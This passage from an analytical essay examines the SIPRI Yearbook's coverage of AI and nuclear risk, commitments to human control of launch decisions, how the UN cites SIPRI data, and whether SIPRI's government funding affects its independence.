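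SIPRI's press office had already put the argument in stronger terms. Smith wrote of "the risk of a war", which the press release changed to "a higher risk of a nuclear conflict". The release also quoted him as saying that the new race carries "much more risk and uncertainty" than the last one, whereas the introduction says the risks "are likely to be more diverse and more serious". DW then quoted the stronger wording and attributed it to the introduction.

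Some headlines went further than Smith. He reported no experiment or new data, but NE Herald's *New study shows use of AI enhances nuclear conflict risk* presented his reasoning as a research result. Daily News Hungary's *Artificial intelligence could unleash nuclear weapons on us, researchers warn* cast AI as the attacker. AI Frontiers' reply that political leaders will always make the final decision is a good answer to that headline but not to Smith, who never claimed otherwise.

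### What human control would cover

The usual remedy is a "human in the loop", a rule that a person must decide whether to launch. This would prevent the case in the doomsday quotation but would do less about Smith's actual concern, which he put to DW as a question: in a world of AI, "who plays the part of Lieutenant Colonel Petrov?" Chatham House warns that the people in charge may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong output. A president who has four minutes and a screen showing an attack as near certain is in the loop, but may have no real way to disagree.

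The SIPRI study *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) examines three areas of risk: nuclear command systems, the ability to strike back after an attack, and non-nuclear weapons that use AI. A rule about launch decisions directly addresses only part of the first area. It would not stop an AI-guided conventional missile from threatening a submarine base, or a faulty intelligence summary from leading a general to believe that war had begun.

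Several nuclear-armed states have nevertheless made promises about human control. In a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise to warning and analysis. AI Frontiers lists two later steps. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch. These commitments do not cover Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and none of them allows outsiders to inspect a command system. The UN General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which Kristensen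 and Korda mention in a footnote.

China and the United States have continued to talk about AI under a new American president. Their leaders held a summit on it in September 2026, and SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) makes recommendations for the dialogue that follows. That dialogue would be a good place to clarify the 2024 understanding, under which AI may not order a nuclear launch, but which doesn't specify how much of the warning, analysis and list of options AI may supply.

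## How governments and the United Nations use the Yearbook

Governments and UN officials rely on SIPRI mainly for figures on military spending. On autonomous weapons and military AI, they seem to depend more on the Institute's researchers and special reports than on the Yearbook.

### SIPRI's own account

In its *Annual Review 2025*, SIPRI reports that UN documents cited its data extensively, that diplomatic training courses used the data, and that media in more than 170 countries covered its work. These claims concern the Institute as a whole rather than the Yearbook alone. SIPRI also ran some of the training itself, such as a four-day course in May 2025 for officials from Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry.

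SIPRI gives a separate media count for the Yearbook. More than 8,520 outlets cited it in the week of its June 2025 launch, more than for any of the Institute's three other major data releases that year. These counts are rough, as SIPRI gives 6,419 outlets on one page and 7,800 on another for the launch of its spending data. They also measure how widely a news story spread, and the June 2025 story was mostly about nuclear weapons.

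### Citations in official documents

The best independent evidence that SIPRI's figures are well regarded comes from *The Security We Need*, a United Nations report on military spending that Secretary-General António Guterres published in September 2025. In it, he argues that governments should rebalance their budgets away from armed forces and towards development. His central figure is the $2.7 trillion that the world spent on its militaries in 2024. *The true cost of peace*, a UN web page about the report, credits this figure to SIPRI. Guterres's staff calculated that it came to $334 per person and projected that spending would reach $4.4 trillion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. The UN used SIPRI's figure even though it has had its own system for collecting spending reports from governments since 1980.

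Most of those figures came from SIPRI's database, updated two months before Yearbook 2025 appeared. The UN relies less on the Yearbook itself. It cites the 2004 and 2012 editions, along with a third SIPRI source, when it says that world spending grew by an average of 5 per cent a year between 2001 and 2009. Given SIPRI's warning about comparing editions, the database would be a safer source for a growth rate. Guterres also names autonomous weapons and AI among the technologies pushing up military budgets, but gives no source for that claim.

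The UN secretary-general's July 2025 report on new technology, *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), does not cite the Yearbook in its section on AI and autonomy, where a citation would have been natural. All four notes in that section cite work by Yasmin Afina, mostly for UNIDIR, the UN's own disarmament research institute. The report links to SIPRI much later, in a description of 3D printing.

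On 30 March 2023 a House of Lords committee questioned SIPRI researcher Vincent Boulanin, whose section on autonomous weapons appeared in the Yearbook later that year. According to the transcript, the UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), he offered "the working definition that we use at SIPRI" and explained that military planners want autonomous weapons partly because they react faster than people and can operate where an enemy jams radio links. The committee drew on SIPRI's expertise, but the exchange is not evidence that its members used the Yearbook.

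Officials may well read the AI chapters without citing them. The chapters largely summarize UN meetings and documents, so a diplomat who wants to quote the GGE will quote it directly. Some official reports also leave little room for outside research. For example, the UN secretary-general's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) consolidates governments' submissions. SIPRI's spending estimates are harder to replace, which probably explains much of the difference in citations.

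### Traces in policy

It is harder to show that SIPRI's proposals have changed what governments do. The GGE's rolling text has two tiers, but that approach was already in the talks before SIPRI published Laura Bruun's report on it in 2024. When Bruun and colleagues describe support for the approach in Yearbook 2026, they cite the GGE's own 2023 report as well as hers. Her report may still have helped governments work out the details.

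The GGE did not adopt SIPRI's definition either. The definition Boulanin gave the House of Lords used the phrase "select and apply force", while the December 2025 draft uses "identify, select and engage".

### The Institute's part in the talks

Several people who write the Yearbook's account of AI diplomacy also take part in it. Bruun spoke at a SIPRI event alongside the GGE's March 2025 session, then covered that session as lead author of the AI chapter in Yearbook 2026. Boulanin, a co-author of the chapter, joined a panel on AI agents at the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, according to SIPRI. GC REAIM (2025), the summit process's expert commission, thanks another SIPRI researcher, Netta Goussac, for commenting on its report before publication. Yearbook 2026 covers the report's launch.

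Governments are partners in some of this work. On 3 March 2026, SIPRI and Canada's Department of National Defence held a side event for GGE delegates in Geneva to present a SIPRI report on how armed forces buy AI (listed in SIPRI's recent news). In the invitation, SIPRI (2026) argued that during procurement, officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. In the report's acknowledgements, SIPRI (2026) thanks the Canadian department and the Dutch defence ministry, which both helped pay for the research.

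SIPRI has also worked with the UN secretariat. From 2022 to 2025 it ran an EU-funded project on the risks of civilian AI with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The partners held six closed roundtables with companies and five workshops for graduate students, among other events. SIPRI's final report, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, concludes that self-governance by the AI community will not be enough and recommends that governments and international organizations coordinate. It carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Boulanin and Jules Palayer, who also worked on the AI chapter of Yearbook 2026, wrote it with Charles Ovink, a UN official. Ovink had testified alongside Boulanin at the House of Lords during the project.

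In September 2026, a few days after the GGE finished its last session, SIPRI hosted a closed meeting in Stockholm for defence and foreign ministries, companies, the ICRC, NATO and others. Participants discussed how governments and industry interact when designing and buying military AI. SIPRI plans to use the wider project to produce recommendations for states on norms, and guidance for industry (SIPRI 2026).

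### Who pays

SIPRI may not be a detached observer of governments, because they fund it and it works alongside them in the talks. Researchers who need interviews, invitations and grants have a reason to be polite and to treat the process as worthwhile, which could affect their accounts without anyone falsifying anything. Bruun and colleagues describe the GGE's 2025 meetings as "focused and constructive exchanges", which could be an accurate judgement or mere politeness, though they add in the same sentence that deep disagreements remained.

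SIPRI's accounts show where the money comes from in broad terms:

| Income (SEK million) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core grant from the Swedish parliament | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| External projects | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| Other operating income | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Total operating income | 104.5 | 112.6 |

Sweden's core grant made up about 25 per cent of SIPRI's income in 2025, down from 27 per cent the year before. Sweden's full share is higher because its ministries also pay for projects, but the accounts do not break project income down by funder. Royalties came to about SEK 153,000, too little to fund the Yearbook.

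The core grant is probably less of a worry than project funding. SIPRI receives the grant whatever it studies that year, whereas a project funder helps decide which questions researchers work on. SIPRI says in a note to its accounts that stable, long-term funding is crucial to keeping its research independent, but about nine-tenths of the growth in its income in 2025 came from projects.

The governments that funded SIPRI's autonomous weapons research were also involved in the diplomacy on these weapons. SIPRI (2025) thanks the foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland for funding *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in September 2025. That month, Sweden and Switzerland joined the 42-state call to move towards negotiations, and a Dutch diplomat was chairing the GGE. In its summary of the report, SIPRI says it wants to help policymakers "advance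 multilateral policy efforts". SIPRI's eight-member governing board is chaired by the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven and has no members from Russia or China.

If the Yearbook's coverage has a slant, it is probably towards the view that the talks matter and that some new rules would be sensible. SIPRI's researchers sometimes argue publicly for a particular course. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, one of them urged governments to get past a "ban or bust" mentality, which is a moderate position in the debate that the Yearbook reports.

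### SIPRI's replies

The Institute's best defence is its footnotes, which let readers check its account against the sources. Of the first 21 notes in the AI chapter of Yearbook 2026, which cover most of its account of autonomous weapons, 14 cite UN documents or papers from the Geneva talks and four cite SIPRI's own earlier publications. The notes are less useful for checking omissions or judgements such as "constructive". For those, a reader would need a second account of the same meeting, preferably by someone with different funders.

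SIPRI also names its sponsors in the special reports, which is how the overlap between funders and negotiating states comes to light at all.

SIPRI's researchers have been willing to criticize the companies they work with. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warned that governments might rely too heavily on industry to make military AI lawful. Alexander Blanchard and Bruun went further in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, published on 26 November 2026, describing a form of regulatory capture in which industry's involvement in policymaking turns into undue influence over rules and standards. They argue that formal control "does not guarantee independent decision making", in response to governments' frequent claim that they alone make the decisions. Officials also need enough knowledge to set the terms on which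 companies take part.

This came two months after SIPRI hosted companies at the Stockholm meeting, and staff from Palantir and OpenAI had attended one of its workshops in February 2025. The essay is good evidence that working with industry has not silenced the Institute. It is a weaker reply to the objection about funding, because the essay is about companies' influence on governments and the objection is about governments' influence on SIPRI. But the same reasoning applies to SIPRI, since formal control over its publications does not by itself make it independent of the ministries that fund its projects.

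### Criticism of the AI chapter, and its readers

The website Security Risks criticized the 2026 AI chapter for its content rather than its neutrality. The reviewer wanted more on private companies, whose capabilities often rival those of governments, and on developing countries that lack the expertise and computing power to take part in AI governance. The first complaint is fair, because the chapter follows intergovernmental meetings and so mentions companies mostly in passing. SIPRI has since addressed some of this gap in a separate report, *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*, on which Blanchard and Bruun based their essay.

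Readers who do not buy the full volume, or who do not read English, can use the free summary. On 21 October 2026 SIPRI (2026) announced that the summary was available in 14 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian, and described the translations as part of its efforts against disinformation. Partner organizations, such as the Razumkov Centre in Ukraine and a laboratory at Waseda University in Japan, produce many of the translations. The full set was ready about four months after the English version, so diplomats could read it before the CCW review conference in November. The previous year's set was not ready until December.
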